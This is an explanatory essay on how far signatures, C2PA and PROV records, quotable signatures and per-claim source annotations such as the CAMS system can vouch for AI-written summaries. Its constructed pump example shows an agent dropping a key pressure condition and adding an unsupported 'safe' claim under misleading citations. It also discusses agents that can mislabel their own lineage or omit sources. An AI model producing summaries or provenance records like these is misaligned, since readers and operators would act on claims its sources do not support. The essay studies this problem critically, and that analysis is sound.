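# Who Vouches for an AI-Written Summary: Signatures, Source Annotations, Attested Pipelines and Reviewer Sign-off

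## What a signature on a summary covers

An AI agent, as the term is used here, is a program that carries out tasks for a person or another program, usually using a language model to read and write. Derived content is text that an agent produces by summarizing, rewriting or merging other texts. Agents pass derived content to each other. For example, one agent might summarize inspection reports, a second might draft a maintenance plan from the summary, and a third might order parts based on the plan without reading the reports. The agent that produces the new text is the rewriting agent, and a later agent that must decide whether to rely on that text is a receiving agent.

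Digital signatures have long been used to show where a file came from and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which applies to US federal agencies, lists electronic mail, funds transfer, software distribution and data storage among their uses. People who receive a payment order or a software update generally want it exactly as the sender released it. Signatures are less suited to summaries, because an agent writing a summary is meant to change the wording. The agent can sign its summary, and anyone can check that signature, but it doesn't cover the wording of the people whose work was summarized.

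### A constructed example

The case below is a constructed one, small enough to check by eye. Two documents describe the pumps at a plant.

- Source A, an inspection report: "Two of the 14 pumps leaked, both above 6 bar. The other 12 were not tested above 4 bar."
- Source B, the maker's data sheet: "Rated for 5 bar."

A bar is a unit of pressure, close to that of the atmosphere at sea level. An agent reads both documents and signs this summary:

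> "Inspectors found that 2 of 14 pumps leak [A]. The pumps are safe at their rated pressure [A, B]."

The letters in brackets are source annotations. Each links a claim, meaning one checkable statement, to the source the agent offers as support for it.

The summary states that the pumps leak but omits the pressure. The inspectors reported leaks only above 6 bar, which is beyond the maker's limit. A plant manager who read only the summary might scrap two pumps that had no reported leaks within that limit.

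The sentence about safety is worse, because neither source states it and the two together do not support it. The maker rates this model of pump at 5 bar, but that is not a finding about these pumps, and the inspectors did not test 12 of the 14 above 4 bar. Yet "[A, B]" makes the sentence look like a careful combination of a limit from one document and a test from the other. A reader who glances at both will see pumps, pressures and leaks mentioned where expected, and could conclude that the sources support the sentence.

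### Hashes, signatures and what the verifier computes

A hash function turns a text of almost any length into a short string of fixed length, called the digest. For SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the digest is 256 bits long, usually written as 64 characters. NIST requires that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a digest chosen in advance, or two different inputs with the same digest. As a result, NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015) states, any change to a message will almost certainly change the digest. In an example from GigaCalculator's *SHA-256 Generator*, the digest of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. If the second "the" is misspelled as "tha", the digest begins 77125ec2 and has no visible relation to the first.

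A signer needs a matching pair of keys, a private one to keep secret and a public one to hand out. In the common schemes, the signer hashes the text and combines the resulting digest with the private key to produce the signature. The verifier hashes the received text again and uses the new digest, the signature and the public key to calculate whether the signature is valid. Neither signing nor verifying takes the meaning of the text into account.

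Besides checking that the signature is mathematically valid, the verifier needs assurance about whose key made it. As NIST illustrates, anyone can generate a key pair, sign a message and attach the name of the President of the United States. Usually a trusted authority provides this assurance by signing a certificate that binds the public key to its owner. The verifier may then conclude that the owner of the key signed exactly these bytes, and the owner will find it hard to deny this later.

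Suppose the inspectors signed source A. If the rewriting agent attached their signature to its summary, the verifier would hash the summary, get a different digest from the report's, and reject the signature. The same would happen if the agent had only changed "leaked" to "leak", corrected a typo, or paraphrased the report while preserving every condition. A failed match therefore shows only that the wording differs, and even a careful rewriting agent has to sign its text with its own key.

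*Quotable Signatures for Authenticating Shared Quotes* (Boyar, Erfurth and colleagues, 2022) describes one exception, a scheme that lets anyone carry a source's signature over to an extract without the signer's private key. The signer splits the text into pieces, such as words, and hashes each piece into a digest. The signer then hashes neighbouring digests together in pairs, repeats this with the results until one digest remains, and signs that one. Someone who quotes a passage sends along the signature and the few intermediate digests a reader needs to rebuild the final digest from the quoted words. The reader can then check the signature without seeing the rest of the text.

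Under this scheme, a quoter can remove words but cannot add or replace any. The word "safe" appears in neither source, so neither the inspectors' signature nor the maker's can cover it. Removing words can still distort a source. "Two of the 14 pumps leaked" is a verbatim extract from source A. If the scheme lets quoters cut single words, so is "The other 12 were tested above 4 bar", which omits only the word "not". Boyar and colleagues partly address this, since the reader's software can detect where words are missing and the scheme may restrict which extracts it allows. If quoters could remove only whole sentences, they could not cut the "not", but they could still leave out the entire sentence about the 12 pumps.

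*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) gives a procedure for the ordinary case, in which the agent signs its own output. In its prototype, each output comes with a signed record containing the output's SHA-256 digest, identifiers for the system and the organization that runs it, and creation and expiry times. The verifier looks up the organization in a registry it trusts, confirms that nobody has revoked the key, checks the signature and dates, and recomputes the digest over the exact bytes it received. These checks establish integrity and origin, but the paper expressly excludes any conclusion that the content is safe or complies with a policy.

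In the pump example, every such check succeeds for the inspectors' signature on source A, the maker's on source B, and the agent's on the summary.

### Four questions about one text

A valid signature settles less than readers may assume. A person handed the pump summary might want to know who signed it, what the agent did to produce it, whether it matches its sources, and whether it is true. Almost any combination of answers to these questions is possible.

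A signature, together with a certificate, shows who signed a particular set of bytes, so it matters which bytes those are. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation explains that in A2A, a protocol agents use to exchange work, an Agent Card describes who an agent is and what it can do, while an Artifact is the output of a task. To check a signed card, a verifier first puts it into a standard form, with fixed ordering and spacing, so that harmless differences in layout don't make the check fail. A valid signature on the card identifies the agent but does not cover a summary the agent later sends.

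A text's lineage is the record of which sources it came from and what was done to them, including what the agent did. In May 2023 the Harvard Library Innovation Lab proposed that AI companies sign their models' output along with lineage information such as which model produced the text, when, and from what prompt. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) formalizes lineage by having each record list its parents, the records it derives from. Following the parents back leads to the roots, which are records with no parents. The roots of the pump summary are A and B. If five more agents rewrote the summary in turn, using no other sources, the roots would still be A and B, and the five repetitions of "safe" would add no evidence about the pumps.

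Signing a lineage does not make it accurate. In an example from *Witnessd* (2026), a proposal for proving how someone made a document, Alice signs a text with her private key. She could have had a language model generate it, then made up a series of drafts and signed each one, and all her signatures would verify. *PCM* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages between agents, notes that an agent that signs its own results with its own key can label them however it likes, so what counts is who filled in the label. Alpay and Alpay's system has to assume that the list of parents is complete, and *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a study of the mathematics of detecting AI text, cautions that a valid signature establishes neither the truth nor the completeness of a recorded history.

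In the pump example, however, the lineage is accurate and complete. The agent read A and B, used nothing else, and summarized them. The fault is in fidelity, the degree to which derived content matches its sources in meaning, without additions, distortions or misleading omissions. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) breaks this judgement into a checklist of narrow questions. The sentence about leaks fails the check for omitting a critical qualifying condition. The sentence about safety fails two others, for exaggerating the scope or certainty of a finding and for including claims without explicit support in the source.

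The pumps are fictitious, but researchers have found similar errors in real summaries. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of how readers perceive research summaries, reviews some of this work. Peters and Chin-Yee compared language models' summaries of scientific papers with the originals and with expert digests, and found that the models tended to exaggerate and overgeneralize. Tang and colleagues found that summaries of medical evidence were inconsistent with the facts and sometimes overstated the results. Both studies used older models, so they are better evidence for the kind of error than for how often it happens now.

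Sometimes a qualification is already missing from the text the agent is given. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that in some fields a model read a paper's main result as stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section. The study covered one model and a few journals from a single publisher, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. An agent that works from an abstract may be faithful to it and still mislead readers about the paper, so anyone judging a summary's fidelity has to name the texts they are comparing.

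Whether a summary is true is a separate question from whether it is faithful to its sources. If all 14 pumps would run at 5 bar for years without trouble, the summary would be true but still unfaithful, because the agent had no grounds in A or B for what it wrote. If instead the inspectors' gauge read 2 bar too high, the two pumps really leaked at pressures just above 4 bar, below their rating, and a flawless summary of source A would repeat a false and dangerous figure.

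Alpay and Alpay prove that checking a signature cannot establish with certainty that the signed statement is true. Because a signer can be mistaken, the same keys, signed statement and verifier inputs can occur in one world where the statement is true and another where it is false. The verifier computes the same result in both, so it cannot be certain to be right in both. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a web standard for signed credentials, notes that verifying a credential does not imply that its contents are true. C2PA, the coalition behind a standard for signed history records on media files, states the same limit for provenance.

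The proof needs a change before it applies to fidelity. Facts about pumps lie outside the documents, but fidelity is a relation between texts, so a reader who has the summary and both sources has everything needed to check it. Verifying a signature, however, doesn't involve comparing the texts. The agent could have signed "Two of 14 pumps leaked above 6 bar; the other 12 have not been tested at their rated pressure" with the same key and the same list of sources, and that signature would also have passed verification.

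### What the receiving agent has to go on

Suppose an operator has asked an agent to set the working pressure at the plant. The agent receives the summary, a valid signature, and a signed list that identifies A and B by their digests, but it may have no copy of either document. C2PA notes that when someone builds a file from several others, the data of those sources usually does not travel with it. Nobody can reconstruct a document from its digest, but if the agent obtains a copy elsewhere, it can hash the copy to check that it is the version on the list.

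The receiving agent also can't learn much from statements in the summary about its own origin or accuracy. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the origin stated in a message's text, the origin implied by its position in a conversation, and the origin that someone has authenticated by means outside the text. If an honest and a dishonest writer could both have produced the same words, the receiving agent can't tell from the text which of them did. Either could type "checked against the inspection report". The rewriting agent's signature does authenticate the summary's origin, including the fact that this agent wrote "[A, B]" after the sentence about safety, but the receiving agent still has only the rewriting agent's word that A and B support that sentence.

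The receiving agent also cannot tell whether the list omits a source. If the rewriting agent had taken its reassurance about safety from a sales brochure and left the brochure off the list, the signatures would still verify. The receiving agent can set the pressure to 5 bar based on the summary, find the inspection report first, or refuse to act until someone it trusts has compared the summary with the report. The checks it has already run give it no reason to choose one of these options over another.

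## The view that a summary is its author's own assertion

One answer to the receiving agent's problem is to treat a summary as an assertion by whoever wrote it, meaning a statement that the writer puts forward as true and can be held to. The summary would not carry the inspectors' authority. The inspectors answer for their report and the maker for its data sheet, but only the rewriting agent, or the organization that runs it, can answer for the sentence "The pumps are safe at their rated pressure."

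### Quoting and asserting

A person who quotes source A has to get the words right. If the inspectors misread a gauge, the quotation is still accurate and the mistake is theirs. Some philosophers hold that a person who passes words along without taking a view on their reliability isn't testifying and works more like an answering machine.

The pump summary contains no quotations. "Inspectors found that 2 of 14 pumps leak" reports the inspectors' finding in the agent's own words. It would be false if they had found something else, even if two pumps do leak. The sentence about safety is the agent's own claim about the pumps, which it backs with "[A, B]" and makes without mentioning the inspectors.

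Philosophers use "testimony" for more than what witnesses say in court. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* applies the word whenever one person tells another something. On the simplest account, described in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Learning from Words*, a speaker testifies that something is so if and only if the speaker asserts it. Jennifer Lackey, the philosopher who wrote the book, finds this too simple, but she also rejects stricter accounts that confuse testimony with good testimony. An unfaithful summary can therefore still be testimony, but it is bad testimony, and the agent that gave it is at fault.

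### Where the reader's grounds for belief come from

Philosophers have mostly held that testimony passes knowledge from speaker to hearer. The publisher's note in the Diversity Reading List's entry on *Learning From Words* calls this thesis almost universally accepted. If the thesis is right, nobody can learn from a speaker something the speaker doesn't know.

That already counts against the pump summary. Neither the inspectors nor the maker knew that these pumps were safe at 5 bar, so a plant manager who believes the summary's claim that they were can't have got that knowledge from either of them.

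Lackey argues that the thesis is false. According to Philosophy Now's review of *Learning from Words*, the usual "belief view" holds that statements express the speaker's beliefs and that the hearer learns from those beliefs. On Lackey's "statement view", the hearer learns by understanding and accepting the words. In one of her examples, a devoutly Christian schoolteacher teaches the theory of evolution without believing it. Her pupils come to know the theory from her, although she doesn't know it herself. Lackey's criterion is whether the teacher's statements are reliable.

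The statement view suits AI agents, because nobody has to decide whether a language model believes anything. The plant manager needs to know how reliable this agent's summaries are. Knowing that the inspectors are reliable isn't enough, since a careless agent can summarize a careful report badly.

Lackey also holds, in *Learning from Words*, that testimony can create new knowledge as well as spread it. Suppose the agent, merging two documents, had written "Both leaks occurred above the maker's limit." The leak pressures appear only in source A, and the limit only in source B. The sentence is faithful to both, but neither the inspectors nor the maker asserted it, and perhaps nobody knew it until the agent put the documents together. So even when a summary is entirely faithful, the agent may be the only one who can answer for a whole sentence.

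Critics of the schoolteacher example reply that whoever taught the teacher the theory did know it. Applied to summaries, this reply means that the agent isn't the only one responsible. The agent is responsible for the step from the documents to the summary, while the inspectors and the maker are still responsible for errors in the documents, such as a wrong gauge reading. The sentence about safety has no such backing, because nobody earlier in the chain knew it or even said it.

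### Created and gathered entries in C2PA

C2PA's standard similarly distinguishes what a signer asserts from what a signer passes on. It attaches a signed history, called a manifest, to a file. The manifest contains entries, which are statements about the file, such as which tool edited it. A signed record lists the entries by their digests. C2PA calls the entries "assertions" and the record a "claim", but neither word has the sense used so far.

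The signed record can have two lists of entries, "created" and "gathered". C2PA attributes created entries to the signer. Gathered entries came from elsewhere in the workflow and the signer doesn't answer for them, although the signature still covers them and would expose a later change. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions*, a guide for developers who use its C2PA tools, explains a created entry as "I created this or made this modification" and a gathered one as "This was already present; I preserved it."

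C2PA illustrates the rule with location data. Many cameras store a GPS position in the photo file. If the signer's digest covers that part of the file, nobody can change the position unnoticed, but the signer is not responsible for its accuracy. If the signer copies the position into a created entry, the signer is asserting it.

The rewriting agent could list its sources under either "created" or "gathered", but it would answer for having used A and B only if it listed them under "created". In the Content Authenticity Initiative's software, the only created entry by default is the hard binding, the digest that ties the manifest to its file. A signer who keeps the default settings therefore answers for little more than which bytes it signed.

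*Content Credentials*, the May 2025 version of the C2PA specification, also distinguishes the software that assembles the signed record from the party that answers for that software. This party is the signer, who holds the private key and is named in the certificate. If a company's agent signs with the company's key, the company is the signer. C2PA's trust model does not cover whether the entries are true. Readers decide that from the signer's identity and whatever else they know.

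### What remains of a source's own record

C2PA uses the term "ingredient" for a file that was used to make another file. Its *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) explains how to record an AI model's inputs, with each prompt or reference file listed as an ingredient labelled "inputTo". C2PA describes these inputs as "contextual provenance rather than compositional derivation", meaning that they are background to the output and not parts of it. Sources A and B would fit this label.

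If source A has no manifest of its own, the receiver's software marks its provenance as unknown and does not treat the missing manifest as an error. The rewriting agent may then make its own claim about what type of source it was, for example that an AI model generated it. C2PA forbids such a claim when the ingredient entry already points to the source's own manifest.

If the inspectors did attach a manifest to source A, the agent's software can copy it into the summary's manifest. The May 2025 specification required this, but the January 2026 version only recommends it. The receiver can check the inspectors' signature on the copied manifest, but it needs source A itself to check that the manifest belongs to that document, because the hard binding matches only source A.

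C2PA deals with this by having the agent's software check source A's manifest and binding when it adds the source as an ingredient, while it still has the source. The software stores the result with the summary, so the receiver can later read that source A passed.

That stored result is also testimony, because the receiver did not see the check and has to rely on whoever reported it. Even a truthful result shows only that the agent had the inspectors' genuine report, and an agent with that report can still write that the pumps are safe.

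C2PA's own example of an AI-written summary has the same limitation. An entry identifies three paragraphs of a PDF as an executive summary from an AI writing assistant, and gives the date and the tool's name and version. A reader learns exactly which paragraphs to check, but the entry doesn't indicate whether they match the rest of the document.

### Derivation relations in PROV

PROV, a vocabulary that W3C published in 2013 for describing the history of data, treats derivation in much the same way. A PROV record can link the summary to source A with the relation "wasDerivedFrom". A narrower relation, "wasQuotedFrom", means that one text repeats some or all of another.

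Whoever writes the record is making these statements. PROV does not require anyone to compare the two texts first, so a writer can apply "wasQuotedFrom" to a loose paraphrase, by mistake or on purpose. But PROV lets people group such statements into a bundle and record its author. A reader can then find out who says that the summary derives from source A, and judge that person's reliability too.

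"wasDerivedFrom" is true of the pump summary, and it would be equally true of a faithful one.

### Edits that an editor can prove faithful

The view that only the author can answer for a summary is weakest where an editor can prove how the new file relates to the old one. With Boyar and colleagues' quotable signatures, for example, the inspectors still answer for every word of an extract, and the reader doesn't need to trust the quoter about the wording.

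Selective disclosure does something similar for a record made of separate fields. The issuer hashes each field and signs the list of digests. The holder later shows only some of the fields, and the reader hashes those and checks that their digests are in the signed list. In C2PA's version, a later signer may remove entries from an ingredient's manifest if the new signed record lists the removals. C2PA also lets software add 16 or 32 random bytes to an entry before hashing it. Without them, a reader could sometimes recover a hidden entry by hashing likely guesses until one matched.

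Zero-knowledge proofs can cover many more kinds of edit. Such a proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. For example, a newspaper could prove that a published image is part of a signed photograph without revealing a bystander at the edge of the original.

1. The camera computes the digest *h* of the full photograph *P* and signs *h*.
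2. An editor cuts out a rectangle that starts *x* pixels across and *y* pixels down. Call the result *Q*.
3. The editor sets out the statement to prove: "I know a photograph *P* whose digest is *h*, and every pixel *Q*(*i*, *j*) equals *P*(*i* + *x*, *j* + *y*)."
4. A program turns this statement into a large system of equations and produces a short proof that the editor knows a solution.
5. The newspaper publishes *Q*, *h*, *x*, *y*, the camera's signature and the proof, but keeps *P* private.
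6. The reader's software checks the signature on *h*, and then checks the proof against *h*, *Q*, *x* and *y*.

To change a pixel of *Q* undetected, an editor would need a different photograph with the same digest, which nobody can feasibly find. The reader therefore doesn't have to trust the editor about the pixels. Although the editor made a new file, the camera's signature still authenticates everything in it.

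The proof shows that the editor did nothing but crop the image, which someone had decided beforehand was an acceptable edit. It doesn't show that the crop is fair. A crop can remove the person a speaker is shouting at, or half the words on a banner.

### Why summaries are different

The method fails at step 3 for summaries. The rule for a crop is one line of arithmetic. To prove a summary faithful, the agent would need an equally exact rule for telling faithful summaries of A and B from unfaithful ones, and people don't agree on any such rule.

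The obvious candidates fail in the pump example. A rule that every word of the summary must occur in the sources, in the same order, would reject honest paraphrases and accept "The other 12 were tested above 4 bar". A rule that a particular model must have produced the summary from A and B is exact, and some proposals for proving how a text was made include signed receipts for such a step. But models can produce unfaithful summaries. The agent could instead prove that a support checker, a program that judges whether a passage supports a claim, had accepted every sentence, but the checker could be wrong.

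Some summaries do have an exact rule. Suppose the inspectors had signed a table listing, for each pump, the highest pressure tested and the pressure at which it leaked, if it did. A program could count the leaking pumps, and a zero-knowledge proof could show that the count is 2 out of 14 without revealing the table. The proof would establish that the count is correct, but not that it is a fair summary of the table, because the count leaves out the pressure, as the agent's sentence about leaks did.

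Whether an omission misleads also depends on what the reader will use the summary for. Someone checking the inspectors' invoice may need only the number of pumps, but someone setting the working pressure needs to know that the reported leaks were all above 6 bar. A complete rule for fidelity would have to consider the reader's purpose as well as the texts.

C2PA's definitions have the same problem. They distinguish a rendition, such as a video re-encoded at a lower resolution, from an "editorial transformation", which alters the intent or meaning of the content. People who disagree about a summary often disagree about whether it altered the source's intent or meaning, and the definition gives them no way to calculate the answer.

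Provable edits therefore limit where the view applies but don't refute it. If an editor can state the rule exactly and prove that the edit followed it, the original signer can still vouch for the content, but the reader of a summary in free prose still has to rely on its author.

### Whether signing commits the signer to fidelity

C2PA's explainer suggests that signers vouch for more than their created entries. In its example, someone crops an image with a tool that doesn't update the manifest. Someone else then opens the cropped image in a C2PA tool, works on it and signs the result. The explainer says this second person "implicitly attests" to the crop, and that people can still trust the image based on that signature.

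This fits awkwardly with the specification, which attributes only created entries to the signer, since no entry mentions the crop. The two can be partly reconciled because the hard binding is a created entry, and the signing software computes it over the cropped image. The signer is therefore responsible for presenting the image in that state. It is less clear that the signer is responsible for the crop being fair, because a signer who never saw the original cannot know what the crop removed.

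Under the explainer's reading, the agent would attest to every change it made in summarizing A and B for the pump summary, including omitting the pressure and adding the word "safe". The case for this is stronger than in C2PA's example, because the agent made the changes itself with both documents available, whereas the later signer in that example inherited someone else's crop.

However, signers often mean something weaker. The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) publishes *Identity Assertion*, an extension for naming the people and organizations behind a file. It advises readers to take a named actor's signature, in general, as a sign that the actor authorized the content or took an active part in it. A manager can authorize a summary without having read the sources. A company might also set its software to sign everything its agents send, in which case nobody would have decided to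 vouch for any particular summary.

The wording of the summary is a better basis for the commitment than the signature. "Inspectors found" is a claim about source A, and citing "[A, B]" is a claim that the two documents support the sentence about safety. Calling the text a summary also leads readers to expect it to include any condition they would need. The agent is committed to all this even if it signs nothing, and the signature makes the commitment hard to deny later. An operator that wants to remove any doubt can define a custom C2PA entry stating that the agent compared the summary with its sources, and list that entry as created.

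### What the commitment is worth without a check

A commitment gives the operator a reason to be careful only if somebody might discover that the agent has broken it. Some made-up figures show how much depends on this. Suppose 1 in 10 of an agent's summaries contains a serious error. A check that catches every error costs the operator $2 per summary, and the operator has to pay $100 each time a customer discovers one. If customers discover a share *d* of the errors, skipping the check costs the operator on average

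0.1 × *d* × $100 = $10 × *d* per summary.

Checking saves money only if *d* is above 0.2. If customers discover one error in 20, skipping the check costs 50 cents per summary, so the operator has no financial reason to spend $2 on checking each one, even though it signed them all.

The commitment is also weak evidence for the reader. In *Learning from Words*, Lackey holds that knowledge from testimony depends on both speaker and hearer, and that the hearer needs reasons to accept what the speaker says. Philosophers disagree about whether the hearer needs such reasons, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the field's main questions. It seems reasonable for a receiving agent to ask for them when it is about to set the pressure in a plant.

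A track record could give the receiving agent some reason to rely on a summary. If someone had compared 200 of the signing agent's summaries with their sources and found 196 of them faithful, that would be some evidence that the next one is faithful too, at least if it deals with similar documents. Signatures help by tying all 200 summaries to one key. But someone still has to make the comparisons, because a careless agent can sign as many summaries as a careful one.

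If the plant manager scraps two sound pumps, the signature helps prove who wrote "2 of 14 pumps leak", and the manager may be able to recover the cost. But the receiving agent has to choose a pressure before anyone has compared the summary with the inspection report.

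## The view that every claim should carry its source passage

Supporters of source annotation want each claim in a summary to link to the exact passage offered as support. A reader who doubts a claim can then read that passage and judge whether it supports the claim, without knowing anything about who wrote the summary. This would let a receiving agent rely less on the rewriting agent's word without having to read every source in full, which would cancel the work saved by the summary.

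Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports about what they find, should attach the source passage to every claim. Such an agent can write a report in minutes, so most of the work falls to the careful reader, who has to find out which passage supports which sentence, what the agent ignored and where the sources conflict. An ordinary citation doesn't help much, because it often points to a whole document, which the agent may have picked only because the topic matched. Many search systems rank texts by similarity, so a search for "Treatment X reduces symptom Y" can return a paper that found the opposite.

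The "[A, B]" in the pump summary has the same weakness. It would be more useful if it quoted the passages:

> "The pumps are safe at their rated pressure [A: 'Two of the 14 pumps leaked, both above 6 bar'; B: 'Rated for 5 bar']."

A reader can now see within seconds that the quotation from A is about two pumps and the one from B gives only a rating. Neither gives a result for the other 12 pumps at 5 bar.

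### How CAMS links sentences to passages

*Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes CAMS (Claim-Anchored Multi-Document Summarization), a system that produces annotations of this kind when it summarizes groups of news articles about the same event.

A language model first splits each article into claims that make sense on their own. For each one, it returns the claim in the model's own words, a word-for-word quotation from the article, and the article's identifier. From source A it might return the claim "Two of the plant's 14 pumps leaked at pressures above 6 bar" with the quotation "Two of the 14 pumps leaked, both above 6 bar".

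Guan uses an ordinary search program, rather than the language model, to find the quotation in the article, because language models miscount positions and invent passages. If the program finds no exact match, it ignores capitals, spacing and punctuation and looks for the most similar stretch of text, which it accepts if the similarity is at least 0.85 out of 1. In Guan's tests, the program matched 88% of quotations exactly and another 9% approximately. CAMS dropped the claims that relied on the remaining 3%.

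Several articles often report the same fact, so CAMS next merges claims that mean the same thing. It converts each claim into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups claims whose embeddings are close. Because "30 killed" and "47 killed" also have similar embeddings, CAMS merges two claims only if each passes as a consequence of the other in an entailment model, which tests whether one text follows from another. The merged group keeps all the passages, so a sentence can later cite three articles for one fact. CAMS also records claims that contradict each other as conflicts.

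CAMS then chooses which groups to include, one at a time. The score of a group *g* is

score(*g*) = *s*(*g*) − 0.5 × (similarity of *g* to the closest group already chosen),

where *s*(*g*) combines how important the group seems with how well its own quotations support it. CAMS adds the group with the highest score and repeats the calculation until no remaining group scores at least 0.6. Suppose *s*(*g*) is 0.9. If the closest group already chosen has a similarity of 0.2, *g* scores 0.8 and can go in. If the similarity is 0.8, *g* scores 0.5 and CAMS leaves it out as largely a repetition.

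CAMS calls the language model again to turn the chosen claims into a summary. The model receives the claims with their group identifiers and must end every sentence with the identifiers of the groups it used, such as "[g3, g7]". CAMS looks up these identifiers in a stored table of passages.

Finally, a separate entailment model checks each sentence in what Guan calls two directions. It judges whether the cited passages support the sentence as a whole, and then whether they support each fact in it. Checking individual facts can catch an unsupported addition to an otherwise accurate sentence, as in "Two pumps leaked above 6 bar, and engineers have repaired both." When a sentence fails, CAMS looks for a better passage or has the model rewrite the sentence. If the sentence still fails after two attempts, CAMS drops it.

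### A guaranteed link, but no guarantee of support

Guan separates two properties that people often treat as one and call "attribution". One is that every sentence points to a source passage. In CAMS, each sentence has at least one identifier, and each identifier points to at least one stretch of a source document. In a document of length *L*, the stretch satisfies 0 ≤ start < end ≤ *L*, so it contains some text and lies within the document.

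This property, which Guan calls an invariant, holds even if every model in the system makes mistakes. A claim enters the table only after the search program has found its quotation, looking up an identifier involves no judgement, and CAMS drops any sentence whose identifiers it can't read.

The other property is that the passage supports the sentence, which Guan treats only as an objective. CAMS tests for support when it chooses claims and again after it writes the sentences, but each test depends on a model that can be wrong.

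Guan acknowledges that any system can easily provide the guarantee by forcing the writing model to use identifiers and keeping a table of what they refer to. Such a system could still write that the pumps are safe at their rated pressure. The annotation would lead to real passages in A and B, and anyone with the two documents could confirm that the quotations are there.

Guan lists five kinds of error that can remain, E1 to E5, and reports their rates in an appendix. The pump examples in this table are invented.

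| Error | What goes wrong | Pump example | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1, extraction | The claim misreads its own quotation | "The other 12 were not tested above 4 bar" becomes "The other 12 do not leak" | 10% of claims lack support from their quotation; 6% after filtering |
| E2, decontextualization | The model fills in a missing name, time or place wrongly | "Rated for 5 bar" becomes "The valves are rated for 5 bar" | 12% |
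| E3, localization | The search finds the same words in the wrong place | "Rated for 5 bar" matches a line about another model of pump | 4% |
| E4, clustering | CAMS merges claims that differ in meaning | "Two pumps leaked" joins "Two pumps leaked above 6 bar" | 3% |
| E5, verification | The entailment model judges wrongly | The sentence about safety passes | When looking for contradictions, 19% of those flagged were wrong, and the model missed 35% |

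Adding these percentages would not give a valid total, because they have different bases and later stages remove some of the earlier errors. The E5 figures also don't show how often CAMS lets an unsupported sentence through, because Guan measured them on the model that finds contradictions between claims, and a different model checks the finished sentences.

Human judges found that the cited passages fully supported 89% of the claims in CAMS's summaries, which is a better guide to the overall result. The remaining claims, about one in nine, had working links to passages that didn't fully support them.

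The entailment check before merging makes a large difference to E4. With the check, 90% of the pairs of claims that CAMS put in the same group belonged together, compared with 71% without it. A wrong merge makes the summary cite an article for something slightly different from what the article reported. Guan says the check slightly lowers recall, the share of matching pairs that CAMS finds, but the reported recall is higher with the check (78%) than without it (73%).

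### What the experiments found

Guan's main result is about facts that appear in more than one document. Guan tested each system on the 450 statements from MultiNews, a public collection of news articles with summaries, for which people had already marked supporting passages in at least two articles. Each system had to point to the sources. CAMS found 64% of them, while Attribute First, an earlier system that picks out passages before it writes, found 38%.

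A system could score well on this test by citing too many articles, so Guan built a control that always cites the second most likely article as well. The control found 57% of the sources, but only 55% of its citations were right, against 75% for CAMS. With merging switched off, CAMS found just 31% of the sources, so the gain seems to come from recognizing that two articles report the same fact.

Guan also tested whether CAMS needs to find the passages before it writes. In an alternative version, the model wrote from the same chosen claims without identifiers, and an entailment model added citations afterwards. According to a separate entailment model, 84% of citations were correct with the original order and 79% with the reversed order. Guan considers these figures close and concludes that the order has little effect on accuracy. But finding the passages first does guarantee that every sentence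 has a citation, whereas the reversed version left 11% of sentences without one because no passage scored high enough.

Guan timed three paid graduate students in computational linguistics as they judged 255 claims from each of three systems. They took an average of 31 seconds per claim when the system cited a whole passage, 14 seconds with Attribute First, which cites parts of sentences, and 9 seconds with CAMS. Checking was therefore about 3.4 times faster with CAMS than with whole passages. Most of the time saved came from citing parts of sentences instead of whole passages, which Attribute First already did.

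The students saw only the claim and the text cited for it, not the rest of the article. This made the comparison of citations fair, but the times cover only judging whether the cited text supports the claim. A student who saw "2 of 14 pumps leak" above the quotation "Two of the 14 pumps leaked" would correctly mark the claim as fully supported, but could not find out about the 6 bar.

CAMS did help with one kind of omission, where a summary reports only one side of a disagreement between its sources. In Guan's example, one article reported that a company blamed an outside supplier for an impurity in a medicine, while another reported that investigators had traced it to the company's own plant in Ohio. The simplest system, a single language model asked to summarize with citations, gave only the company's version. On 245 news stories with known conflicts, CAMS presented both sides 61% of the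 time, compared with 22% for Attribute First and 18% for the single model.

All of these tests used English-language news, and the human judgements of support come from one collection of articles. The tests are weaker evidence about inspection reports, where a condition may appear only once.

### Cited, supporting and omitted sources

A working link proves only that the agent cited a passage. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of methods for tracing what AI agents do, define three relations that a source can have to an answer:

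- The agent has cited a source for a claim if it has declared that the source supports the claim.
- A source supports a claim if a person or program has compared the two and judged that it does.
- The answer omits a source if the agent had it available but it supports none of the claims in the answer.

Wang and colleagues distinguish citation errors, where the agent cites a source that doesn't support the claim, from attribution gaps, where a source supports the claim but the agent didn't cite it.

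They count a claim as supported if taking the passage as given makes the claim well enough founded to meet a standard that the checkers set beforehand. Checkers who leave this standard unstated will disagree with each other. Detailed logs can show that an agent received a passage and when, but somebody has to read the passage and the claim to judge whether the support meets the standard. Wang and colleagues rank an agent's own citations as the weakest kind of record, because the agent is reporting on itself.

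An agent may even have written a sentence by reworking a passage that doesn't support it. The sentence about safety is an example, and it fails a support check against either passage alone or both together.

An agent can also choose its sources poorly and still cite support for most of its claims. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) counts a claim as supported if an entailment model gives a probability of at least 0.5 that it follows from the cited source. To account for poor choices of source, it multiplies the share of supported claims by the share of the correct sources that the agent cited. If the cited sources supported 90% of an agent's claims, but the agent cited only half of the correct sources, its score would be 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

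### Why annotations miss omissions

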